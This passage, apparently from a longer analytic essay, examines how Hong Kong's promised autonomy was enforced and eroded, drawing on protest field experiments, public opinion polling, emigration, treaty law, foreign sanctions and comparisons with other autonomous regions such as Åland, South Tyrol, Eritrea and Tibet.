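Weingast's theory, like many recent models of protest, assumes that people are more willing to resist when they expect others to join. Cantoni and colleagues tested this before the march of 1 July 2016. They emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and 1,234 students who had grown up in the city completed all three parts of the study.

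A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other students in the study planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, 17 per cent. Everyone then guessed how many would attend, with a small cash bonus for accuracy. Two weeks after the march, the students reported whether they had gone.

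| First guess | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched, without the news | Marched, with the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Economists call this a game of *strategic substitutes*, in which one person's action reduces another's reason to act. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's chance of marching by about half a percentage point.

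The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. Only 37 students marched, and just one of them was in the group that had guessed high and received no news. Three more marchers in that group would have cut the measured effect from over six points to under four. The effects still looked unlikely to be due to chance when the researchers compared them with 10,000 random reshufflings of who received the news. The direction of the effect is probably right, though its size is less certain.

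Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. Protesters may need only a certain number of people to make their point, so others can stay home if they expect that many to march. The students also believed that a bigger protest was both more likely to succeed and more likely to bring a violent crackdown. And joining a small march shows politically active friends more commitment than joining a large one.

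This would make a movement partly self-limiting. Suppose organisers persuade an extra 10 per cent of students to march, and everyone hears about it. If each point of expected turnout lowers actual turnout by half a point, the final gain is only about 6.5 per cent. Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking the half-point estimate too literally, and accept that the effect could reverse at other levels of turnout. June 2019 is a good reason for caution, because the second huge march was bigger than the first.

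They also expect this effect to reverse where protest is plainly illegal. If a crackdown is certain, a larger crowd no longer makes one more likely, and it spreads the risk over more people. Hong Kong since 2020 is much closer to that case. In 2016, news of a poor turnout led some students to join the protest, but under the new conditions it would give them another reason to stay at home. Protests can then stop even if a majority would march in a large enough crowd.

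### A paid first march

*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) tests whether attending one protest makes people more likely to attend the next. The keenest people march every year, so comparing past marchers with everyone else cannot answer the question. In 2017 the researchers instead offered a random 45 per cent of students at the same university HK$350 (about US$45) to spend five minutes collecting information on the size of the July crowd. Another 20 per cent could earn the same amount by reporting on crowds in metro stations the next weekend, and the rest received no offer. Students in the metro group were no more likely to march than those with no offer, so extra income alone did not increase turnout.

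Among the 849 students who completed the study, the march offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 1 per cent. A year later, in 2018, nobody received an offer, but students who had received the earlier one were still about five points more likely to march.

The researchers had also sorted students into 98 groups by subject and year of study, and varied how many in each group received the offer:

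| Share of the group offered money in 2017 | Effect of the offer on a student's attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Down about 3 points |
| Half | Up about 3 points |
| Three-quarters | Up about 8 points |

Students kept marching only if many classmates had also received the offer. In the groups with the most offers, students reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, and those who planned to march in 2018 were far more likely to follow through. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that students kept marching because their political views had changed, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

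The two experiments' apparently conflicting results can both hold because one measured the effect of turnout among a whole student body and the other measured the effect of close classmates. One more person may be unnecessary in a large crowd of strangers, but friends make the day more enjoyable and easier to organise. Theories of coordination therefore need to explain more than how people agree on what counts as a breach. People also need habits and friendships that bring them back, and a government can break these up without changing anyone's opinion. Police refused permission for the July march in 2020, and its organiser, the Civil Human Rights Front, disbanded the following year.

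Students are not typical residents. About 45 per cent of those sampled had joined the 2014 protests, compared with under 5 per cent of the city's population, according to a 2019 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues. Both experiments also involved small, legal marches that stayed peaceful.

### What residents told pollsters

The University of Hong Kong's Public Opinion Programme asked residents about "one country, two systems" every half-year from 1993. These figures come from HKUPOP's *On the whole, do you have confidence in "One Country, Two Systems"?*

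| Half-year | Confident | Not confident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1994 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| July–December 1997 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| January–June 2003 | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| July–December 2007 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| January–June 2012 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| July–December 2014 | 42% | 52% | 7% |
| January–June 2017 | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| January–June 2019 | 41% | 55% | 3% |

Confidence rose by about 26 points between the first half of 2003 and the second half of 2007. The government's retreat on the security bill may have helped, but the economy was also recovering from the SARS epidemic. The long decline began in 2009, well before the occupations of 2014. By early 2019 the balance of opinion was the worst in the series, and very few people were still undecided. Young people had lost confidence earlier than most. Hong Kong Free Press' *Occupy one year on* (2015) reported that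 67 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 had no confidence in September 2015.

The programme left the university in mid-2019 and became the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute (HKPORI), which planned to rely on donations. Police raided its office in July 2020, the day before the opposition's primary, which the institute was helping to run. Its deputy chief executive, Chung Kim-wah, left for Britain in April 2022, citing "red lines", according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Senior member of Hong Kong pollster leaves city for the UK* (2022).

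That summer the institute found that 29 per cent of residents rated Beijing's Hong Kong policies negatively, down 15 points from a year before, and the overall response was the most favourable since 2012 (Hong Kong Free Press' *China's policies on Hong Kong receive record high positive appraisal* (2022)). Some residents had surely changed their minds as order returned, but others may have become more careful about what they told telephone pollsters.

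A *list experiment* can measure this kind of caution. Each person in one group sees a few harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Cantoni and colleagues used this method on their students in 2016. When asked directly, 46 per cent supported independence for Hong Kong, and the list estimate was only slightly higher, within the margin of error. Support for using violence was 22 per cent when students were asked directly and about 39 per cent on the list.

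The students had therefore been fairly open about everything except violence. Advocating independence has since become a crime too, so their openness in 2016 is a poor guide to how honestly people answer after 2020. Repeating the same list experiment would show whether direct answers about independence now differ from the list estimates, and the size of any difference would be much better evidence of hidden opinion than an ordinary approval rating.

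In June 2023, after a government risk assessment, HKPORI said it would drop about a quarter of its regular questions and stop publishing the answers to about a third of the rest, according to The Diplomat (2023). The affected topics included ethnic identity, the Tiananmen killings and the police. HKPORI continued to ask a broader question, whether respondents were confident in Hong Kong's future. In May 2024, 45 per cent said they were confident and 51 per cent said they were not (HKPORI, 2024). In September, HKPORI found that both figures were 49 per cent.

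The tracking polls ended on 13 February 2025. HKPORI's *A Statement on the Future Development* (2025) announced that the institute was suspending all the research it paid for itself. It said the institute had always obeyed the law but had to pause "in the current environment". Cheung's *Hong Kong polling body halts self-funded research amid national security probe* reported that national security police had questioned the institute's head, Robert Chung, weeks earlier about whether he or the institute had helped a fugitive. Police had added Chung Kim-wah, by then in Britain, to their wanted list in December. The security secretary, Chris Tang, said the questioning had "absolutely nothing to do" with poll results, according to Green Bean Media's *Bad news add gloom in Year of the Snake*. Even if that is true, the suspension ended the city's longest public record of what residents thought of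 the promise of "one country, two systems".

Path of Democracy, a think tank led by the government adviser Ronny Tong, still publishes a "one country, two systems" index, which combines a local survey with international ratings. The index stood at 6.14 out of 10 for late 2024, and its score for the city's autonomy was 5.21. Tong called the results reassuring and said that people were confident in the principle (RTHK's *People confident about One Country, Two Systems* (2025)). But in the think tank's survey, 48 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the Legislative Council and 29 per cent were satisfied.

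### Leaving

Many residents moved away instead of continuing to resist. The government estimated at the time that there was a net outflow of about 89,000 residents in the year to mid-2021 and 113,000 in the year after. Pandemic travel rules inflated these figures somewhat, because some of the people counted were only waiting abroad to return.

The main new emigration route was to Britain. Before 1997, residents could register as British Nationals (Overseas), a status that gave them a passport but no right to live in the United Kingdom. On 31 January 2021, seven months after the National Security Law, Britain opened a visa that lets these nationals and their close families live and work there and apply to settle after five years. More than five million people were eligible. In February 2026 the British government said it had granted over 230,000 of these visas and that nearly 170,000 people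 had moved. That month it also extended the visa to more of the nationals' adult children.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who dislike how an organisation is run can either complain or leave, and that leaving can weaken the complaints if the most determined critics go first. The 170,000 people who moved to Britain are only about 2 per cent of Hong Kong's population. But if about a million people were willing to march in 2019, and most of the emigrants were among them, the movement lost well over a tenth of its potential marchers. The loss is probably greater, because Bursztyn and colleagues found that people keep marching when their friends do, and those who stayed may have lost the friends who would have persuaded them to march.

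Emigration cannot explain the better poll results of 2022, though. Even if 200,000 people had left by then, all of them critics of Beijing, the share of critics would have fallen only from 44 per cent to about 42, not to 29.

Mass emigration can also hurt the stronger party by taking away skills and money, so in theory it should help enforce the promise. Hong Kong's government reduced this loss by recruiting replacements through new visa schemes, which brought in more than 200,000 people by 2025, most of them from the mainland. The population returned to about seven and a half million. The British visa protected the families who left, arguably more effectively than anything else they were offered, but it did nothing to preserve Hong Kong's autonomy.

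### Did protest provoke the crackdown or delay it?

Beijing's supporters blame the protesters. A commentary in China Daily (2024) called the unrest of 2019 an "insurrection" that had done staggering harm to the city. Some people who sympathised with the protesters' aims also think they overreached and should have gone home once Lam suspended the bill. The timing supports this view, because the Communist Party's leaders decided in late 2019, when the violence was at its worst, to impose a security law. The students in the 2016 experiment had already predicted that bigger protests would bring harsher repression.

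On the other hand, the 2003 march delayed a security law for 17 years, about a third of the 50 years of autonomy Hong Kong had been promised. During that time residents held an annual vigil for the Tiananmen dead, read *Apple Daily* and elected opposition legislators. The government introduced the extradition bill, and without resistance Hong Kong would have begun sending suspects to mainland courts in 2019.

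If the 2003 bill had passed, Beijing might have seen less need for the far harsher law of 2020. The bill would have created no Security Office and would have left trials to ordinary judges and juries. But passing it would not have stopped later legislators from toughening the law or removed Beijing's objection to open elections.

The provocation argument also holds only if Beijing was content with the city before 2019. By then, Beijing had already claimed "comprehensive jurisdiction" and removed six elected legislators. In Macau, which had seen no comparable unrest, officials barred 21 candidates from the 2021 legislative election as disloyal. With less unrest, Hong Kong's opposition would probably have had a few more years and faced a less sweeping law, but Macau's experience makes it doubtful that the opposition would have gained much more.

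## The treaty and its outside enforcers

Hong Kong's residents could embarrass Beijing by marching, but they could not bring a claim under the Joint Declaration, because it was an agreement between two states. Britain could bring one as a party to the treaty. The two governments registered it with the United Nations in June 1985, so either could cite it before UN bodies. But an international court can normally hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, either in advance or for that case, and the Joint Declaration has no clause accepting any court's authority.

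In *The Legal Status of Hong Kong after 1997* (1986), the German lawyer Georg Ress called the treaty's lack of a dispute procedure striking. The four occupying powers' 1971 agreement on Berlin, for example, included one. China had reason to avoid an outside judge because it considered Hong Kong its own territory. Britain may also have been reluctant. Ress suggested in a footnote that a permanent joint body might have drawn Britain into acting as a guarantor.

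### The Joint Liaison Group

The treaty set up a Joint Liaison Group through which the two governments met regularly. Each sent five members, led by a diplomat of ambassador's rank. The treaty's second annex defines the group as "an organ for liaison and not an organ of power". When its members disagreed, they referred the question back to their governments for further consultation, so no dispute could be decided against either government without its consent.

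Before 1997, the group settled many practical matters, such as which air service, investment and extradition agreements Hong Kong would keep. In 1991 it reached the compromise that limited the Court of Final Appeal to one overseas judge per case. But when the Standing Committee issued its first interpretation in June 1999, six months before the group closed, the group could have done no more than discuss it.

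Ress had recommended that both governments keep the group going after 1 January 2000, arguing that China would benefit by showing that it meant to honour the treaty. They let it end, and from then on Britain could press China on the treaty only through ordinary diplomacy.

### The options in the 1992 file

In October 1992 the last British governor, Chris Patten, proposed giving more residents a vote in the colony's elections. China accused Britain of breaching the Joint Declaration and threatened to tear it up. That December Margaret Thatcher, who had left office two years earlier, asked the Foreign Office what Britain could legally do if China indisputably broke the treaty after 1997. Bunten (1992) sent the answer, *Chinese Non-Observance of the Joint Declaration*, to her former adviser, Charles Powell. Thatcher had a personal interest in the question because in December 1984 she had assured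 Hong Kong's political leaders that Britain would not hesitate to raise any breach with Beijing, as the journalist Gary Cheung found in declassified papers.

The reply, in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong* (1992), covers four options in less than a page.

If one side seriously breaches a treaty, the other can end or suspend it. The Foreign Office thought this would have little practical value, because China would already have Hong Kong. Ress had reached the same conclusion from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on the general rules for treaties. Ending a treaty does not undo what the parties have already done under it, so sovereignty would not return to Britain. It would also release China from the promises it had not yet broken.

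**The International Court of Justice.** Britain could not bring a case against China at the International Court of Justice without China's consent, because China had not accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, as some states do for most disputes. Dr Slinn, a legal expert, told MPs that Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council to have accepted it in advance, according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *House of Commons Select Committee on Foreign Affairs enquiry* (1993). Slinn expected any breach to be left to ordinary negotiation.

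Britain could complain to the UN Security Council if it thought a breach endangered international security, but China would veto any resolution. When the United States requested a formal meeting on the coming National Security Law in May 2020, China opposed it, and members discussed Hong Kong only informally and in private.

China has no veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Foreign Office expected it to ignore a critical motion, as many other countries did. Britain probably could not have won the vote anyway. At the UN Human Rights Council in June 2020, 27 countries criticised Hong Kong's new national security law in a joint statement, while 53 supported China in another.

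British officials had studied the problem before. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Breach of Joint Declaration* (1992), a letter sent two weeks after Thatcher's answer, asks for a copy of a longer analysis from about 1990. A legal adviser's memo of November 1992, in the same Foreign & Commonwealth Office file as the reply to Thatcher, confirms that China could not lawfully cancel the treaty on its own. It reaches much the same conclusion about remedies, that Britain was left with political and economic pressure.

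Other writers have since suggested routes that the 1992 note does not mention. In The Diplomat, the political scientist Simon Shen discussed former American consul general Kurt Tong's proposal to take China to the International Court of Justice. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so it would have to show that the breach had harmed it directly, and China would still have to consent.

An advisory opinion is more promising because it does not need China's consent. The General Assembly asked the Court for one on the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from its colony of Mauritius. The Court's 2019 opinion went against Britain and was not binding, but in 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius. For Hong Kong, a majority of the voting states would first have to support the request, and judging by the numbers from 2020, that majority would be hard to get.

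Shen also considers the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the South China Sea case that the Philippines won against China in 2016. The comparison is weak because the Joint Declaration has no provision for compulsory arbitration. The Philippines could start its case alone because both countries had ratified the UN's law of the sea convention, which makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes. Even then, China ignored the ruling.

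### Is the treaty still in force?

In 1992, five years before the transfer, Chinese officials were already describing Hong Kong after 1997 as purely an internal matter. British diplomats were to reply that a party to a treaty has "a legitimate interest under international law" in seeing its guarantees carried out, according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Future of Hong Kong constitutional development* (1992).

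China's position later hardened. In late 2014 its embassy told a group of British MPs, whom Beijing had barred from visiting Hong Kong, that the treaty had covered only the years up to 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called it a "historical document that no longer has any realistic meaning", according to the South China Morning Post's *Storm in a teacup over Sino-British Joint Declaration*. *Is China abandoning its obligations in the Sino-British Joint Declaration?* (Leung, 2017) links the change to the State Council's 2014 White Paper and finds that Hong Kong officials then also changed how they spoke about the treaty.

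More recent statements are worded more carefully. The Chinese Embassy's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) says that the treaty was essentially about China resuming sovereignty, that China governs the city under its constitution and the Basic Law, and that Britain has "no right of supervision". The HKSAR Government repeated most of this in October 2026, and neither statement claimed that the treaty had expired.

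Britain first declared a breach in February 2016, after Lee Bo, a bookseller with a British passport, disappeared from Hong Kong and turned up in mainland custody. In 2020 it declared further breaches over the National Security Law and the removal of legislators. After the new election rules of March 2021, it said China was in an "ongoing state of non-compliance". The foreign secretary was still using the phrase in 2023, according to *Hong Kong nat sec law goes beyond genuine national security concerns* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). A minister repeated it on 6 November 2026 in a written answer, *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (UK Parliament, 2026).

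Under treaty law, the claim that the Joint Declaration ended in 1997 is very weak. China promised to keep its policies unchanged for fifty years after the transfer, so it could only fulfil the promise then. Ress also argued that China could not escape its obligations by citing changed circumstances, because treaties that settle a boundary are an exception to that defence. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers promises about how a territory will be governed. The Vienna Convention does not strictly apply, because China joined it only in 1997 and it is not retroactive, but the relevant rules were already binding as customary law.

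A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, because any government could then cancel its obligations by passing a statute. China therefore cannot defend a breach by saying that it governs Hong Kong under the Basic Law, which is domestic law.

China's argument about supervision is stronger, because the treaty gave Britain no right to inspect anything. But a state can object to a breach without a right of supervision, just as a lender with no right to inspect a borrower's accounts can object to a missed payment.

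Whether China has broken the treaty depends on the clause. The Security Office and its power to send cases to the mainland are hard to reconcile with the promises on local policing and final adjudication. Britain's case on elections is weaker because the treaty is vague about them. China's best reply is that the first of its twelve policies refers to upholding national unity and territorial integrity, which arguably leaves room for a national law against secession. A commentary in China Daily (2023) goes much further, suggesting that nobody who had read the treaty and knew the city could think China had breached it.

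No court is likely to settle these questions. After the Tiananmen killings, Britain proposed a Basic Law article barring any interpretation or amendment inconsistent with the Joint Declaration, the South China Morning Post reported from declassified files. The drafters did not include it, and even if they had, the Standing Committee would have had the final say on what counted as inconsistent.

### What other governments did

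Since the legal routes led nowhere, foreign governments turned to publicity and economic pressure, mostly after 2020.

| Measure | Since | Main cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| British six-monthly reports | 1997 | Criticism |
| EU annual reports | 1998 | Criticism |
| UN human rights reviews | Before the transfer | Criticism, non-binding recommendations |
| End of separate American trade treatment | 2020 | Harder access to controlled technology through Hong Kong |
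| American sanctions on officials | 2020 | Personal losses for nearly 50 people |
| Suspended extradition treaties | 2020 | Fugitives out of reach |

Under a 1992 US law, American officials were to treat Hong Kong separately from the mainland, in trade and many other matters, for as long as it was sufficiently autonomous. The threat of losing this treatment was the closest thing Hong Kong had to an outside penalty announced in advance. On 27 May 2020 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told Congress that the city no longer qualified. The National People's Congress voted for the security law the next day. In July President Trump ended most of the separate treatment.

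The trade loss was small. Most of what Hong Kong ships to the United States comes from the mainland and was already subject to the tariffs on Chinese goods. Goods made in the city and sold to Americans were worth about HK$3.7 billion in 2019, roughly 0.1 per cent of Hong Kong's total exports. The United States had more to lose from a wider trade conflict, because it sold Hong Kong about US$26 billion more in goods that year than it bought. The tighter controls on technology probably mattered more, since mainland companies had been able to buy it through the city. Trump's order also ended the Fulbright academic exchange with Hong Kong, which hurt residents but not Beijing.

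The United States also required Hong Kong goods to be labeled "Made in China". Hong Kong challenged this at the World Trade Organization and won in December 2022. But the United States, like Beijing, was able to avoid a judgment it didn't want. It appealed to a body that no longer had any judges, so the ruling never took effect.

The United States first sanctioned officials in August 2020, listing 11 people, including the Chief Executive, Carrie Lam. By March 2025 it had listed nearly 50. The sanctions freeze any American assets the person has and make most banks unwilling to deal with them. Lam said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. Luo Huining, then head of Beijing's Liaison Office, claimed to have no foreign assets and offered to send Trump $100 to freeze. Sanctioned officials could still be promoted. John Lee, listed in 2020 as security secretary, became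 Chief Executive in 2022, and Chris Tang, listed as police commissioner, succeeded Lee as security secretary.

A law that Trump signed in July 2020 allows the United States to impose a more serious penalty by punishing foreign banks that do significant business with listed officials. Losing access to dollars could cripple a large Chinese bank, but it would also disrupt the financial system that American banks and Hong Kong's residents rely on. The Treasury did not name any banks in the years that followed.

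Canada, Australia, Britain, New Zealand, Germany and the United States suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong in July and August 2020. Like Britain's visa route, the suspensions protected critics who had already left, but they could not help anyone still in the city.

The European Union did less. Member states agreed in July 2020 to restrict exports of equipment that police could use for repression. The European Parliament asked for more, including a UN special envoy and a possible case at the International Court of Justice, but it does not control the member states' foreign policy. The EU needs unanimity to impose sanctions, and in 2021 Hungary blocked even a joint statement on Hong Kong. The EU still publishes its annual reports, most recently in September 2026.

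The treaty still has one useful effect at the United Nations. Because the Joint Declaration kept the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in force in Hong Kong, the independent experts who monitor the covenant review the city. They do not review the mainland, because China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. In July 2022 the experts called on Hong Kong to repeal the National Security Law and to stop applying it in the meantime. The Hong Kong government rejected their criticism. The experts, whom Beijing does not appoint, cannot enforce their recommendations, but their review forces officials to answer detailed questions.

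### Did the penalties change anything?

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. The best-known survey, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counted about a third of 204 twentieth-century cases as at least partly successful. They found that sanctions worked more often when the demand was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, than when it was a change in how a country is governed. Robert Pape, an American political scientist, reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Both counts leave out threats that succeeded before any sanctions were imposed.

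No study appears to have isolated the effect of the Hong Kong sanctions. Such a study would be hard to design because the measures all came within a few months, during a pandemic and a wider dispute between China and the United States, and there is no comparable case without sanctions. The sanctions had no visible effect on Beijing's political plans. Beijing removed four legislators three months after the first sanctions on officials, and it rewrote the election rules four months after that.

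The evidence of an effect on finance is better. In August 2021 the Standing Committee was expected to extend China's new law against foreign sanctions to Hong Kong. Banks in the city could then have faced Chinese penalties for obeying American sanctions and American penalties for ignoring them. Bankers were alarmed, and the Standing Committee put off the vote. It never publicly explained why, so the evidence is only suggestive, but the delay is consistent with Beijing's care for the city's financial system in other matters.

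### Jimmy Lai

By 2026 much of the diplomacy over Hong Kong was about one prisoner, Jimmy Lai. Lai is a British citizen, but Beijing treats him as Chinese and does not recognise a second nationality. Even the written terms gave Britain limited room to object. In a memorandum exchanged alongside the 1984 treaty, China stated that Hong Kong Chinese who held British travel documents would get no British consular protection in the city, as Ress notes. The memorandum covered colonial passports, not full citizenship like Lai's, but Beijing applies the same principle to him.

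Trump had promised to get Lai out, and in May 2026 he said he had discussed the case with Xi Jinping. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, a week before Xi was due in the United States, Lai's son Sebastien asked for his father's release on humanitarian grounds, according to Newsday's *Jimmy Lai's son pleads in Washington for his father's release* (2026). After the visit, Trump confirmed that he had raised the cases of political prisoners, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he discussed release of political prisoners with Xi* (2026).

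In November Trump sounded close to giving up on Lai's release. He told an American broadcaster that China intensely hated Lai, and that Xi had described Lai as the leader of the unrest in Hong Kong. Noovo Info's *Trump fait état d’une «haine» de la Chine* (2026) also reports that Beijing had freed a mainland pastor, Ezra Jin, earlier in the year after Trump raised his case. Xi had not agreed to free Lai, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump casts doubt on Jimmy Lai’s release ahead of Xi meeting* (2026).

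The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved arguments over AI chips and export controls. Eleven days later, a Hong Kong court began hearing arguments on confiscating Lai's assets (ABC News, *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets*, 2026). Lai was still in prison in early December 2026.

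The contrast with Jin suggests that American pressure can free a prisoner when Beijing has little objection to releasing him. Lai's release would matter a great deal to him and his family, but it would not restore *Apple Daily* or change the law under which he was convicted, and Trump would have used some of his influence with Xi to get it.

### Too late, too small or aimed elsewhere?

Most of the penalties came after the National Security Law, but their timing does not explain their failure very well, because Beijing imposed the law knowing that penalties were possible. American law had tied the city's trade treatment to its autonomy since 1992, and a second law, enacted in November 2019, threatened sanctions on officials. Beijing may have doubted that Trump would act, since he was also pursuing a trade deal with Xi, or it may have expected him to act and decided that it could withstand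 the penalties.

The small size of the penalties is a better explanation. In the worked game, with a less valuable city and a greater threat (b = 8 and g = 47), overriding the promise was worth 21 more to Beijing than keeping it. To change the decision, a penalty that was certain to be imposed would have had to exceed 21, and one that Beijing thought only 40 per cent likely would have had to exceed 52. None of the measures actually taken looks large compared with what Beijing thought was at stake in 2019. Measures that might have been large enough, such as cutting off major banks, would also have hurt Hong Kong's residents and the countries imposing them.

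A penalty meant to restore autonomy also has to end when autonomy returns. Suppose control is now worth 6 a year to Beijing, and restoring autonomy would be worth 5 because investors and residents would not fully trust it again. A penalty of 2 a year that ends on restoration reduces the value of control to 4, so restoration becomes the better choice. If the penalty continues whatever Beijing does, restoration is worth only 3 and control is still better. The American law of 1992 allows a president to restore separate treatment if the city becomes autonomous again. But neither Washington nor London seems to have published which specific changes would end the other measures, and some of them, like the technology controls, serve American interests that have little to do with Hong Kong.

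Withdrawing separate treatment also has a drawback as a penalty, because Hong Kong's autonomy rests partly on foreign recognition of it as a separate place. When the United States applies the same labeling and export rules to Hong Kong as to Shanghai, Hong Kong becomes less separate without any action by Beijing.

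## Other autonomous regions compared

The foreign penalties did not change Beijing's policy, but we can't tell from Hong Kong alone whether a stronger guarantee, such as an international court or a local army, would have. The closest available test is a comparison with other regions to which a much larger state had promised autonomy, some with outside enforcement and some without.

The table compares seven autonomous regions by who interprets the promise of autonomy, who polices the region, who can amend the terms and who guarantees them from outside.

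| Region | Interprets | Polices | Can amend | Outside guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland, Finland (1921) | Finland's president and Supreme Court, after a joint committee reports | Åland's own police | Finland's and Åland's parliaments together | League of Nations, until 1946 | Intact, and wider than in 1921 |
| South Tyrol, Italy (1946) | Italy's Constitutional Court | Mostly national police | Italy's parliament, by constitutional law | Austria, which can now go to the International Court of Justice | Weak until 1972, strong since |
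| Macau, China (1999) | Standing Committee | Macau's own police | National People's Congress | Portugal, under a treaty with no tribunal | Economy intact, politics tighter |
| Tibet, China (1951) | No procedure; Beijing in practice | Chinese army and a small Tibetan force | No procedure | None | Dissolved in 1959 |
| Eritrea, Ethiopia (1952) | UN General Assembly, in its lawyers' view; the emperor in practice | Eritrea's own police | The same | UN General Assembly | Dissolved in 1962 |
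| Jammu and Kashmir, India (1950) | India's Supreme Court | State police and the Indian army | India's president, with local consent | None | Revoked in 2019 |
| Iraqi Kurdistan (2005) | Iraq's Federal Supreme Court | Kurdish police and army | Iraq's parliament and voters, with the region's consent to any cut in its powers | None by treaty | Survives with less land and money |

Independent enforcement alone does not determine whether a region's autonomy lasts. Tibet closely fits the pattern of autonomy lasting with independent enforcement and failing without it, but most of the other regions do not.

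### Åland and South Tyrol

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Finland and Sweden, with about 30,000 people. When Finland broke away from Russia in 1917, the islanders asked to join Sweden. In June 1921 the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, which agreed to protect their language, land ownership and self-government. A League commission had recommended letting the islanders vote on leaving if Finland refused these guarantees. Finland therefore knew it might lose the islands if it refused, while Britain never had a comparable threat to use against China.

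Åland's parliament could complain about a breach to the Council of the League of Nations, which could ask the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion. The islanders never used this procedure, and it lapsed when the League dissolved in 1946. Their autonomy continued, and Finland widened it in 1951 and 1991. The League's guarantee may have got the arrangement started, but it cannot explain why the autonomy has lasted since 1946.

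Finland can amend Åland's autonomy law only if two-thirds of Åland's parliament agrees. Hong Kong's Legislative Council had a similar veto over changes to the election rules until Beijing bypassed it in 2021. Åland and Hong Kong each have about 0.5 per cent of their country's population, so relative size does not explain the different results.

South Tyrol is a mainly German-speaking province that Italy took from Austria after the First World War. Mussolini's government closed its German schools. In 1946 a democratic Italy promised Austria that the province would have self-government, but two years later it gave most of the powers to a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. South Tyrol had little real autonomy for more than two decades, despite the treaty and a democratic central government.

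Austria took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 1960. Italy was willing to take it to the International Court of Justice, but Austria preferred political talks because the 1946 text was vague enough that Austria might lose there. A bombing campaign and years of negotiation followed. Italy accepted a package of 137 measures in 1969, and a new autonomy statute took effect in 1972. Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992. An agreement allowing either country to take future disputes to the Court came into force the same year, but neither has done so.

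The political scientist André Lecours compares South Tyrol and Flanders with Scotland and Catalonia, where secessionism is stronger, and argues that autonomy weakens secessionism when it can adjust and expand over time. Barter (2024) quotes this argument in a survey of types of autonomy in *Understanding Self-Government*. The terms of Hong Kong's autonomy left little room for such growth. The main expansion they provided for was universal suffrage, and Beijing controlled whether it happened.

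### Eritrea and Tibet

Eritrea had the strongest guarantee on paper. In December 1950 the UN General Assembly resolved that the former Italian colony would become a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia. A UN commissioner helped write Eritrea's constitution. His legal advisers concluded that only the General Assembly could amend or interpret the federal terms, and that it could take up any violation.

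Eritrea's federation with Ethiopia began in 1952. Over the next ten years, Emperor Haile Selassie's government suppressed Eritrea's parties and newspapers, took down its flag and replaced its official languages with Amharic. In November 1962, Eritrea's assembly voted under heavy pressure to dissolve the federation. Eritreans had petitioned the United Nations, but it did not intervene. No member state had a duty to act, and the most powerful one, the United States, had a military communications base in Eritrea by agreement with the emperor.

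The General Assembly was an independent guarantor in the sense that Ethiopia did not control it, but a guarantor also needs a reason to act. Austria had one in South Tyrol, whose German speakers were former Austrian citizens and important to Austrian voters. Eritrea had no such sponsor. It won independence in 1993 after thirty years of war, and Barter lists it with East Timor, South Sudan and Bangladesh as countries that became independent because a government refused to recognise their autonomy.

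Tibet is the closest Chinese precedent for Hong Kong. Chinese troops defeated Tibet's army in October 1950, and in May 1951 Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed the Seventeen Point Agreement. Beijing promised not to force reforms on Tibet or change its political system or the position of the Dalai Lama, its religious and political leader. Tibet accepted Chinese troops and agreed to merge its own army into theirs. The agreement had no court to enforce it, no amendment procedure and no guarantor.

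Beijing left the Tibetan government in place for eight years. But it imposed land reform on Tibetan areas further east, which it said the agreement did not cover, and revolts broke out there in 1956. Refugees and fighters moved west. In March 1959 an uprising began in the capital, Lhasa. The Dalai Lama fled to India, and Beijing dissolved his government. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement.

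In Tibet, as in Hong Kong, Beijing's restraint ended during unrest, which it then gave as its reason for taking control. But Tibet's unrest was an armed revolt, and the 1951 agreement was a surrender after a defeat. The later form of control may be a better comparison. Barter describes Beijing ruling the region, which it still calls autonomous, through loyal ethnic Tibetan officials whom it has educated. Hong Kong's "patriots" have a similar role, though the city is far freer and richer.

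### Kashmir and Kurdistan

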